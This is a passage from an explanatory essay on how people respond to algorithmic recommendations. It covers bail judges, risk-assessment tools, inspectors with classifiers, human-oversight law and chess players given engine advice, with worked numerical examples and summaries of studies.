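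Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants did not know that, and whether delegation is sensible depends on how reliable they had reason to expect the tool to be. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three leading models, all three failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the others, so someone who has never seen a film has some reason to repeat what such a tool tells her.

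They also suggest that having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stays the same and confidence rises past it. For example, a person who answers whenever her confidence is above 40 will decline at 30 and answer at 76. Researchers would have to compare equally confident people with and without AI advice to tell the two explanations apart.

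Correct answers fell by about 18 for every hundred questions, which neither explanation accounts for. If the advice had only filled gaps in people's knowledge, they would have given more wrong answers without giving fewer correct ones. Some participants must therefore have given the chatbot's answer where they would otherwise have answered correctly, either because they deferred to it despite remembering the detail or because they asked before trying to remember.

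## Officials who bear the blame for overruling a recommendation

The people who followed a chatbot's wrong answers in the experiments above risked a few cents at most. A judge who releases someone against a computed recommendation risks public blame if that person then commits a violent crime. The recommendation may change the decision without changing the judge's estimate of the danger. It becomes the default, which the judge can follow without having to defend the choice, and the judge alone is held responsible for departing from it.

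### The same belief and a different decision

Suppose a judge thinks a person has a 40% chance of reoffending if released. She counts a release that ends in a new offence as a loss of 1, and detention as a loss of 0.5. The expected loss from release is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so she releases the person. Now suppose software recommends detention, and overruling it adds a loss of 0.15 because she would have to explain herself and would worry about the decision. The expected loss from release is now 0.55, so she detains the person, although she still puts the risk at 40%.

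| Judge's estimate of the risk | Cost of release, no recommendation | Cost of release against a recommendation to detain | Cost of detention | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Release either way |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Changes from release to detention |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Detention either way |

The recommendation lowers the risk at which the official detains people from 50% to 35%, so it changes her decision only for people whose risk is between those two figures.

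McLaughlin and Spiess call such preferences recommendation-dependent. In their model, the judge pays the extra cost only if she overrules the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. Let a be the harm of a release that ends in an offence and b the harm of detaining someone needlessly. Without a recommendation she detains anyone whose risk is above b / (a + b), the same threshold as for the biopsy. If the software recommends detention, and a mistaken release against its advice costs her an additional Δ, the threshold falls to

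b / (a + b + Δ).

With a and b both equal to 1 and Δ equal to 0.5, it falls from 50% to 40%.

McLaughlin and Spiess give an institutional and a psychological reason to expect such a cost. Institutionally, a doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that she followed accepted practice, and a hiring manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the pre-employment test favoured the candidate. Psychologically, people tend to feel losses more keenly than gains and may treat the recommended action as the point from which they measure both. The institutional cost probably depends on the direction in which an official overrules the recommendation, because if a judge detains someone against a recommendation to release, nobody will find out whether the detention was needless.

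### When an algorithm should stay silent

In this model, a stronger fear of overruling makes people follow recommendations more often and never improves their decisions, because they stop acting on what only they know. Suppose the software puts the average risk in a group of 100 people at 55% and recommends detaining all of them. The judge can tell from the hearings that 50 of them have a risk of 40% and the other 50 a risk of 70%. Using the costs in the first example, she would release the first 50 at an expected cost of 20 and detain the rest at a cost of 25, for a total of 45. If overruling costs her 0.15 each time, she detains everyone and the total is 50, the same as it would be without hearings.

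For a group whose average risk is 90%, the judge would rarely learn anything that justified release, so a recommendation to detain would waste little of her information. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose that software should recommend an action only when it is confident that following the recommendation would improve on the judge's own decision, and otherwise give a neutral output. They prove that a designer who can use neutral outputs can do at least as well as either the judge or the machine alone. If the software is always neutral, the judge's own decisions stand. If it always recommends its best action, the judge can match it by complying, and she overrules it only when she expects the gain to outweigh the extra blame she risks. The proof requires that she interpret recommendations correctly and that nobody blame her for mistakes made after a neutral output.

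A score can create the same pressure even without a recommendation. A doctor who sees "85% likely" and orders no test has to explain that decision if the patient turns out to be ill. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding scores in the middle range can improve decisions, even though the doctor has less information.

### Recommendations added to a score that judges already had

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a change in Kentucky that added recommendations to a risk assessment already in use. Most studies of risk assessment, such as the one in Dane County, instead compare judges who receive both a score and a recommendation with judges who receive neither.

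Kentucky's assessment was a checklist, mostly about criminal history, that gave each arrested person between 0 and 24 points. Scores of 0–5 counted as low risk, 6–13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Within a day of the arrest, a court officer described the case to a judge by phone and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided in a few minutes. From 8 June 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could overrule the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

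Judges already had the risk levels, so this recommendation should have changed nothing if recommendations work only by conveying a prediction. Albright proposes instead that a recommendation reduces the blame for a release that goes wrong, since the judge can point to the legislature. Suppose a judge counts setting money bail as a loss of 0.3, and the blame for a crime after release as a loss of 1. At a risk of 40%, release has an expected loss of 0.4, so she sets money bail. If the recommendation cuts the blame to 0.7, the expected loss falls to 0.28 and she chooses release. McLaughlin and Spiess's version differs in that the judge incurs a penalty for refusing the recommendation, rather than gaining protection by following it. Both versions predict that more people at low or moderate risk will avoid money bail, with no change for those at high risk.

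That is what happened in the roughly 131,000 cases Albright analysed from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk people without money bail. After the law, that share rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

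The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had ignored. Part of the 15-point increase could therefore come from judges considering a prediction for the first time. To exclude this effect, Albright compared people with almost the same risk scores on either side of the line between moderate and high risk.

After the law took effect, people just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges reacted to the word "high" and because more of the people just above the line had felony convictions. The remaining 6.2 points are the effect of the recommendation. Since 16% of people just above the line avoided money bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

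The subtraction still assumes that judges used risk levels equally often before and after the law. Albright tested this at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If the label mattered less before only because some judges had not heard it, they had used it in 7.9 / 9.9, or about 80%, of cases. Hearing "moderate" instead of "high" could then account for at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points, and the recommendation's own effect is at least

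6.2 − 0.2 × 8.1 = 4.6 points.

This gives Albright's final range of 4.6 to 6.2 points, or a 30–40% increase.

The range is less certain than it looks, because it is calculated as if the 80% were exact. The two gaps behind that figure do not differ significantly, and the data from before the law cover less than three months. If judges had used risk levels in only half of the earlier cases, the same calculation would give a lower limit of about zero. A second test, in which Albright looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no points, is more reassuring. Judges could tell without a label that these people were low-risk, yet their chance of avoiding money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

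### Was it blame?

Kentucky's judges responded to the recommendation itself, but nobody measured what they feared, and the evidence about liability is anecdotal. Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, and a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man freed on low bail killed someone. In a later abstract of the paper, Albright no longer mentions liability and attributes the effect more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

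That wording also covers effort, since a judge who complied did not have to think of a reason. Some judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature, because the recommendation was part of a statute and they thought they ought to follow it.

The recommendations may also have changed judges' beliefs about risk. Judges heard "moderate" without being told what probability it stood for. When the state recommended releasing such people, a judge could reasonably conclude that moderate risk was lower than she had assumed. Albright's test rules out a change in belief only if judges already knew what the levels meant. Such a change is much less plausible for people with no points and a minor charge, so their cases are the best evidence that something other than belief affected judges' decisions.

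### Different responses for Black and white defendants

In a March 2024 version of the paper, Albright reported that the recommendation raised the rate of release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, judges were about equally lenient with white and Black defendants of low or moderate risk. Afterwards, white defendants in this group were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although the law made the same recommendation for everyone in the group.

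Black defendants had higher scores on average, but this explains only part of the gap. If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail. The actual difference was 9.3 percentage points. One possible explanation is that judges were less willing to follow the recommendation when the defendant was Black.

The gap could also arise even if no judge treated Black and white defendants differently. A brief on Kentucky and Virginia from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges varied greatly in how closely they followed recommendations. If the judges who followed them most closely worked in mostly white counties, white defendants would have benefited more. Albright controlled for each judge's average leniency, but that does not remove differences in how much each judge responded to the law. Researchers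 would have to compare Black and white defendants before the same judge to separate the two explanations.

The change in bail decisions also freed fewer people than one might expect. According to the American Constitution Society's brief, full compliance would have raised the release rate of low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 4. Some defendants pay money bail and go home, so dropping the requirement frees only those who could not have paid.

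### A system that police rarely overrule

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to assess her risk of further violence. Officers answer a standard set of questions about the case, and the software computes a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers may overrule the result, but Spanish officials have said officers accept it about 95% of the time.

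Kentucky's judges made the recommended decision in only about 46% of the cases to which the recommendation applied, but that was up from 31% before it was introduced, so we know it influenced them. We have no such comparison for the 95% in Spain, so we can't tell how many decisions the software changed there, just as we couldn't for the doctor who agreed with her software in 90 of 100 cases.

The officers also answer the questions VioGén uses to compute the risk. An officer who is worried about a woman may answer the questions he is unsure about in the way that suggests more danger, and then accept a result that already reflects his view. His influence on the result would not appear in the override rate.

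The rate also depends on the rules for overriding. If officers may raise a risk level but not lower it, an officer who thinks a level is too high counts as accepting it. Even where both changes are allowed, we would expect fear of blame to make officers accept high results more readily than low ones. If an officer lowers the level and the woman is then killed, the decision was his alone, whereas an officer who raises it needlessly has wasted some police time. Comparing override rates at each risk level with the ratings officers made before they saw the result would show whether this happens.

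### Telling changed costs from changed beliefs

An experiment could give some judges a score and others the same score with a recommendation. Any difference in their decisions would then be due to the recommendation. But as in Kentucky, the recommendation may affect decisions by telling judges what the score means, rather than by protecting them from blame. The experimenter could prevent this by choosing at random the score at which the software starts to recommend detention, and telling the judges so. The recommendation would then add no information about the defendant, but it would also offer little protection from blame, because a judge could hardly defend a decision by citing a randomly chosen cutoff.

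Albright cites research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on a similar but accidental experiment, in which officials had miscalculated some of the sentences recommended under sentencing guidelines. Recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences that judges imposed. However, judges who did not notice the mistake could have taken the recommendation as information about what the crime deserved.

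Researchers could also ask judges to state the probability of a new offence before deciding, much as Agarwal and colleagues asked radiologists to state probabilities. If a recommendation changes decisions among judges who state the same probability, it must be affecting something other than their beliefs about risk. This method depends on people expressing their beliefs accurately as numbers, which the radiologists did imperfectly.

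A more direct test would vary the blame for overruling the software while keeping its output the same. If a recommendation to detain raised the detention rate by 3 percentage points when nobody would learn that a judge had overruled it, and by 10 points when a supervisor would, the additional 7 points would come from being observed.

Elections also change how closely the public watches judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Judges' beliefs about risk probably don't follow the electoral calendar, so this is better evidence than the Kentucky result that judges try to avoid blame. But they might be afraid to release dangerous people before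 an election even without a recommendation. To show that judges also fear blame for overruling the recommendation itself, researchers would need to compare these judges with others who faced elections but saw no recommendation.

Advice can alter preferences even where blame plays no obvious part. In *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019) studied a trial of software that advised people on health insurance. They found that the advice affected people's choices, and they raise the concern that algorithmic advice may change what consumers want. A change in preference after a recommendation is therefore not enough to show that someone feared blame.

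### The case for making departures costly

McLaughlin and Spiess treat the extra blame for overruling a recommendation as a distortion because they assume that the decision-maker would otherwise weigh mistakes as the institution does. But a judge who worries about bad publicity may already be too reluctant to release people. In that case, a recommendation to release reduces her share of the blame and brings her decisions closer to what the public would want. Kentucky's legislature seems to have had this in mind. Judges had been granting release without money bail to 32% of defendants, and the legislature recommended it for 90%.

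Discouraging officials from overruling recommendations also makes sense if they overrule good ones for bad reasons. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Suppose that of 100 overrides, 40 correct a mistake and 60 introduce one. Preventing all 100 would result in 20 fewer mistakes. A mild penalty would reduce mistakes further if it mainly deterred the 60 bad overrides, as it would if judges were less confident in those than in the good ones.

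The same blame would also discourage the remaining 10% of judges, whose overrides may draw on information that the algorithm lacks. A court could track each judge's overrides and let these judges depart from recommendations more freely, but it would need many cases per judge to tell skill from luck. It would also have to decide what counts as a worse decision. Angelova and colleagues evaluate decisions by their accuracy, but a judge may accept the predicted risk and still overrule a recommendation out of mercy for a very young defendant.

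Public blame is a poor way to discourage weak overrides, because it falls almost entirely on releases that go wrong. It would deter judges from overriding recommendations to detain, but not recommendations to release. Requiring judges to write down a reason for every override would apply equally to both kinds. It would discourage the weakest overrides only if it took more effort than saying "flight risk" over the phone.

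## Operators with an alarm and their share in the decision

Engineers have tried to measure how much a person contributes to a decision made with a machine, which the acceptance rate for VioGén does not measure. In their much simpler task, an operator looks at ambiguous evidence, sees whether an alarm has gone off, and answers yes or no. The experimenter sets how reliable the evidence and the alarm are, and can therefore calculate what an ideal operator would do.

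Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, gave this task to 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played quality inspectors in a factory. The items were rectangles on a screen. Defective items were longer on average, but some were shorter than some intact ones. A classifier showed a red light beside each rectangle it classed as defective and a green light beside the rest. Four in ten items were defective. Students gained a point for each right answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

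### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory uses two numbers to describe an inspector. One is sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well she can tell defective items from intact ones. Here it is the difference between the average lengths of defective and intact items, in standard deviations. If she rejects every item longer than the midpoint between those averages, she judges about 69% of items correctly when d′ is 1 and 87% when it is 2.3.

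The criterion, β, is how strong the evidence must be before she rejects an item. It is a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing this length in a defective item divided by the chance of seeing it in an intact one. If p is the probability that an item is defective, the best criterion is

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a wrong acceptance),

where each cost is the gap in points between the right and the wrong answer. A wrong rejection costs 2 points, because the student loses one instead of gaining one, and a wrong acceptance costs 3. Without the classifier, β is 0.6/0.4 × 2/3 = 1, so she should reject an item whenever its length is more typical of a defective one.

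A classifier with a sensitivity of 2.3 raises p, the probability of a defect, from 40% to 82% when it shows a red light and lowers it to 9% when it shows a green one. The best criterion becomes about 1/7 after red and 7 after green. After a red light, the operator should accept an item only if its length is at least seven times as typical of an intact item as of a defective one.

She therefore needs two cutoff lengths, one for each light. The ideal distance between them is 2 ln(7)/d′, where d′ is her own sensitivity. This is 3.9 standard deviations if her sensitivity is 1 and 1.7 if it is 2.3, because an inspector with weaker evidence of her own should give the light more weight. An inspector who ignores the light uses a single cutoff.

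### Measuring the human share

To measure how much of the outcome comes from the person, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, take the uncertainty left in the action once the machine's output is known, and divide it by the total uncertainty in the action:

human share = H(action | machine output) / H(action).

H is entropy. For a yes-or-no action with probability q of yes, it equals −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). It is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

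Suppose an alarm sounds on half the trials, and the operator ignores 10% of the alarms and acts on 10% of the trials without one. She acts on half of all trials, so the total uncertainty about her action is 1 bit. Someone who knows whether the alarm sounded can predict her action correctly 90% of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.47 bits. Dividing this by the total gives her share in the decision, 0.47. The table gives the share for other rates of departure from the alarm.

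| Departures from the alarm | Human share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 |

An operator who always did the opposite of what the alarm indicated would also have a share of 0, because the alarm would still determine every action.

The share measures how much an operator influences the decision, not how accurate the operator is. If the alarm is wrong on 10% of trials of each kind, an expert who overrules it on exactly those trials has a share of 0.47 and is always right. An operator who overrules it at random on 10% of trials has the same share but is right 82% of the time.

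An operator's share in the decision can mislead even as a measure of the alarm's influence. Suppose half the trials contain a signal, and an operator and an alarm are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. If the operator never looks at the alarm, they still agree on 90.5% of trials, because both are usually right. Her share is then 0.45, although the alarm affected none of her decisions. A low share can therefore occur because the operator defers to the alarm or because she is good at the task. To tell which, an experimenter would have to hide the alarm on randomly chosen trials, as the court in Dane County hid the PSA.

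### Inspectors who overruled a better classifier

Half of Douer and Meyer's students had rectangles that were hard to tell apart, and half had easier ones. Every student worked with both a weak classifier and an accurate one, and did 50 practice trials with each before the 50 that counted.

| Student's sensitivity | Classifier's sensitivity | Ideal share | Measured share | Ideal distance between cutoffs | Measured distance |
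|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The students adjusted in the right direction, contributing less when the classifier was better and more when they could see the difference themselves. The large error is in the second row, where students had poor evidence of their own but an accurate classifier. By the formulas above, an ideal operator in their position overrules the light on fewer than 2% of trials. An operator whose cutoffs are only 2.0 apart, centred on the midpoint, overrules it on about 10% and is right in only about four in ten of those cases. Students in this row reached a combined sensitivity of 2.0, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

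Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability. That may be part of it, but students with the hard rectangles rated their own ability lower than the other students rated theirs, and both groups rated the accurate classifier above the weak one. Perhaps they knew which source was better and still moved their cutoffs too little, much as the radiologists moved too little towards the AI. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports an experiment with 127 people in which performance with a diagnostic aid was again consistently below the best possible. The researchers concluded that people use such aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

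Even an accurate classifier can leave the operator with much to do. Suppose its designers, to avoid missing defects, set it to show red for 99.6% of defective items and 65% of intact ones. Its sensitivity is still 2.3, but an item with a red light now has only a 51% chance of being defective. For an inspector with a sensitivity of 1, Douer and Meyer calculate that her ideal share in the decision rises from 12% to 73%. She can trust a green light almost completely, but nearly four in five lights are red, and she has to judge those items mostly by eye.

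### Advising and supervising

Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon that identifies targets by itself. One version fires only if an operator authorises it, and the other fires unless the operator stops it. In the model, an ideal operator with unlimited time has the same share in the decision in both versions, because she has the same information and the same final say.

The automation's role itself seems to affect how real operators behave. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, adapted the model to account for how the automation's role is presented, and tested it on an aided detection task with 400 participants. People contributed less to the outcome when they only supervised automation that made the decisions than when the automation advised them. The adapted model's predictions generally matched what people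 did.

The result does not show which step of the chain changed. Supervisors may have examined the evidence less carefully. They may also have felt that they needed a justification to step in. That would act like the penalty officials face for overruling a recommendation, and push the two cutoffs further apart. A smaller contribution is not necessarily worse. The students with hard rectangles and an accurate classifier overruled it too often, so a supervisory role might have improved their results. With a poor classifier, the same reluctance would let more mistakes through.

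The original model also assumes that people and machines behave the same way throughout. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer drop this assumption by modelling decisions whose conditions change over time.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by its place in the causal chain. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution, as when an operator must authorise the weapon. She is "on the loop" if decisions take effect by default but she can prevent or change them, as when an operator can only stop the weapon. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

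People on the loop can intervene at different times. Some set limits in advance, such as how sensitive a car's emergency braking should be, because nobody could intervene during the braking itself. Others read the logs each week and adjust the system for future cases. Only a supervisor who watches the system live can change the case at hand, by stopping a decision before it takes effect.

This classification describes a person's position, which doesn't determine her human share, the degree to which her actions vary independently of the machine's output. If every benefit decision needs a clerk's approval and she always approves what the software proposes, she is a gate with a share of 0. A supervisor who reverses a tenth of the decisions of each kind is only a switch, but her share may be close to one half.

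The label also depends on which process it describes. In the chest scan example, the software writes "biopsy recommended" without the doctor's help, so she is outside the process that produces the recommendation. But she is part of the process that leads to the biopsy, because it doesn't take place until she orders it.

Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the machine. They describe an intensive care clinician who supervises a warning system and, after long use, has come to see danger in the patterns the system detects. She can still override its alerts, but if the system misses a kind of danger, she may have learned to miss it too.

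### What Article 14 requires

European law contains both kinds of requirement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and many lawyers read it as requiring a person in the loop. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Baum and Laux argue that this calls for a switch, held by someone prepared and equipped to use it. The clerk who approves everything might satisfy the wording of Article 22, but she would not oversee the system effectively. The same person can hold both roles, though Baum and Laux warn that someone who has to keep a process running may be too involved in it to criticise it.

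Article 14 of the EU AI Act also names automation bias. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, especially when a system gives recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output. These duties do not apply yet because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

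Awareness of automation errors may not help much, since explaining them to Skitka's students beforehand reduced only one of the two kinds. A warning could even do harm where people already rely on a machine too little. The inspectors with hard rectangles needed to know how much better the classifier was than they were, and a general warning against trusting it would have made them rely on it even less.

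It is also hard to check whether oversight works. An overseer who watches a reliable system closely and would stop any serious mistake may go months without intervening, so her share would be 0, the same as the clerk's. Planting occasional errors, as Skitka did in the flight simulator, would distinguish the two.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, even if the operator has the final say. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it decided alone and to organise oversight accordingly. The paper does not offer a legal interpretation.

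### Customers who know that a banker was involved

The alarm experiments and the two laws concern what a person does to the machine's output. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) found in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* that a person's involvement can also affect whoever receives that output. They worked with a large German savings bank that was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

An AI trained to predict which borrowers would default was correct for 73% of loans in a test set. Twenty-seven bankers then each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating for each, and made a final recommendation to invest or not. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. If the AI recommended investing in half the cases, and the bankers departed equally often from both kinds of recommendation, the bankers' share in the decision was about 0.88. Despite this large share, their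 recommendations were not clearly better or worse than the AI's alone. They were about 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant, although a small loss remains possible with so few bankers and loans.

In the second stage, 130 customers at two branches decided whether to invest in ten loans, received advice, and decided again. Yang and colleagues randomly split them into three groups and told the first that the advice came from an AI, the second that it came from a banker working with an AI, and the third that it came from a banker. The third group received the same advice as the second but was not told that the banker had used an AI.

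Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to end up with the recommended decision when a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI advised alone (standard error 4.6). The two groups received different advice on six of the ten loans, and the analysis adjusts for this. On the four loans with identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without.

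Customers followed the banker with an AI about as closely as they followed the banker alone. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that customers did not expect the combination to be especially accurate. Customers could also have thought that bankers were better judges of loans than an AI. An online experiment suggested that the reason was instead emotional trust, meaning comfort with the adviser. In the bank, the effect was stronger for riskier loans.

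The bail trial assumes that the AI's output has an effect only through the decision. The bank experiment shows why this assumption is worth checking, because customers responded to the banker's involvement even when the banker had left the advice unchanged. They gained money as a result, since the advice was right for seven of the ten loans, but with worse advice the same trust would have lost them money. The bankers had assessed the loans, but customers could not see how much each banker had contributed, and they might have responded the same way to a banker who approved whatever the AI proposed.

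## Chess players given a move or only a warning

Software can indicate an answer, as the lights in the factory experiment did for every item, or it can signal only that a decision matters and leave the answer to the person. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of output in an experiment with chess players. They circulated it as a working paper in 2025 and summarised it in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* on INSEAD Knowledge. Their "action signal" names the best move, while their "attention signal" only marks the moment as critical.

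### The assisted move and the moves after it

About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held master titles. They played full games under three conditions. In some games, the software showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only told them that such a moment was important, and in the rest they had no help. Chess suits this comparison because engines play much better than people, so the advice is almost always right and researchers can grade every move.

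Players who received action signals chose better moves at the critical moments, and chose them quickly. On the moves that followed, without guidance, they made more mistakes and took longer. Players who received attention signals slowed down. Their moves at the critical moments improved less, but their later moves also improved. Players did better with either signal than without help.

The published summary gives the direction of these effects but the size of only one. For expert players, attention signals provided over 70% of the benefit of action signals, while less experienced players gained less from them. If that figure covers the whole game, even experts did better when they saw the move, despite their weaker play afterwards. The difference by experience makes sense, because a warning helps only players who can find the right move once they know to look for it.

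### Why the later moves got worse

Poulidis and colleagues explain the results this way: an action signal substitutes for a player's judgement, while an attention signal complements it. A player normally chooses a move by imagining a few candidates, her opponent's replies and her own answers to those. This search gives her a move and a rough plan for the next few. If she is given the move, she can skip the search, but then she reaches the next position without a plan. If she is only given a warning, she still has to search, but she knows that the effort is worthwhile at that moment.

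The thinking times at the critical moments are the best evidence for this. Players decided quickly when they saw the move and slowly when they saw only a warning, which is consistent with the move cutting their search short and the warning prolonging it. One participant also admitted becoming "lazy" and trusting the action signals without calculating. Dell'Acqua's earlier paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same kind of substitution. In his model, people have less reason to stay attentive as an AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse joint results.

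The later mistakes fit this explanation but have another possible cause. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out that an engine's best move is best only if the player follows it up perfectly. They value a move by the result to expect when the person plays the rest of the game herself:

value of a move to the player = E[result | this move, then the player's own moves].

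Narayanan and colleagues show that an AI that can intervene only once should suggest the move with the highest value to the player. This can differ from the move a chess engine recommends. For example, a sharp attacking move might give a player a 90% chance of winning with perfect play, but only 30% if she misses a difficult follow-up. If she finds the follow-up half the time, her chance of winning is 60%. A quieter move that gives her a 70% chance however she continues would be better for her, but the engine recommends the attack because it assumes perfect play.

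Players who received action signals may therefore have made more mistakes because the engine led them into positions too hard for them, however carefully they thought. This would also explain why they took longer. Poulidis and colleagues call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect, a name that would fit either cause.

Lack of time is a less likely cause, because players saved time on the assisted moves, but it could be more of a problem with warnings. *A check for rational inattention* (2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare the benefit of thinking longer about a move with the disadvantage of having less time for later ones. Skilled players balanced the two, while weaker players already spent too long on single moves.

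The two main explanations for the later mistakes are that players skip their own search for a move and that the positions are difficult. Researchers could separate these by showing the engine's move only after the player has studied the position for a minute. Most of the mistakes should disappear if they come from skipping the search, but remain if they come from difficult positions.

### Whether the advice comes first or second

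The chess signals arrived before the player had chosen a move. Advice that comes first may act as an anchor, pulling a person's own estimate towards it. People may also move towards advice because it is good, so to test for anchoring, an experimenter has to vary the order and keep the advice the same. For example, two groups of doctors might read the same scans and see the same AI estimate of 60%. Those who see it at the start might settle on 50%, and those who first write down their own estimate of 20% might settle on 35%. Both groups end up with the same evidence, so the difference of 15 percentage points would come from the order.

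The example does not show which group is closer to the truth. Asking a doctor for her judgement first can anchor her to her own estimate instead of the AI's, because she may stick to the 20% she wrote down.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that people cling to their own judgement. It re-analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. People's own judgement differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own 80% of the time when the AI was wrong.

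This stubbornness also appears when the advice comes from humans. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, tournament chess players made their own choice, then saw advice from other players and ignored more of it than they should have.

Berger and colleagues propose an alternative called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. The table applies Berger and colleagues' averages to 100 cases, and the person and the AI disagree in 34 of them. The last row assumes that the AI's answer always stands.

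| How the disagreement is settled | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person sees the advice and decides | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| AI's answer stands | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The tree corrects more of the first person's mistakes but also accepts more of the AI's. Because the AI was right in more than half of these disagreements, the tree improves accuracy overall. Berger and colleagues estimate that it was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than AI advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. It required a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases.

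On these averages, however, following the AI in every disagreement would have been just as accurate, without needing a second person. In some tasks, though, people with advice did better than the AI alone, and the tree did better still. The tree may also be preferable where the law or the public expects a person to approve the decision.

If everyone's mistakes were unrelated, the tree would do better than the AI more reliably. With p_H as the accuracy of each person and p_AI as the accuracy of the AI, its accuracy would be

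p_H × p_AI + p_H² × (1 − p_AI) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H.

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If people are 70% accurate and the AI is 80% accurate, the tree would reach 82.6% accuracy. The formula assumes that the second person is equally accurate whether the first person or the AI is wrong. In the data, people tended to get the same cases wrong as the AI. The second person was right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right, but only 47% when the AI was wrong.

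Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given alone, so nobody in these datasets worked in a confirmation tree. In a hospital, a senior doctor who settles disagreements would know that every case she receives is disputed, which might change how she reads it. The choice of second person also matters, since people paired with someone from the least accurate third did slightly worse in the tree than they did with AI advice.

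### Explanations and forced thinking

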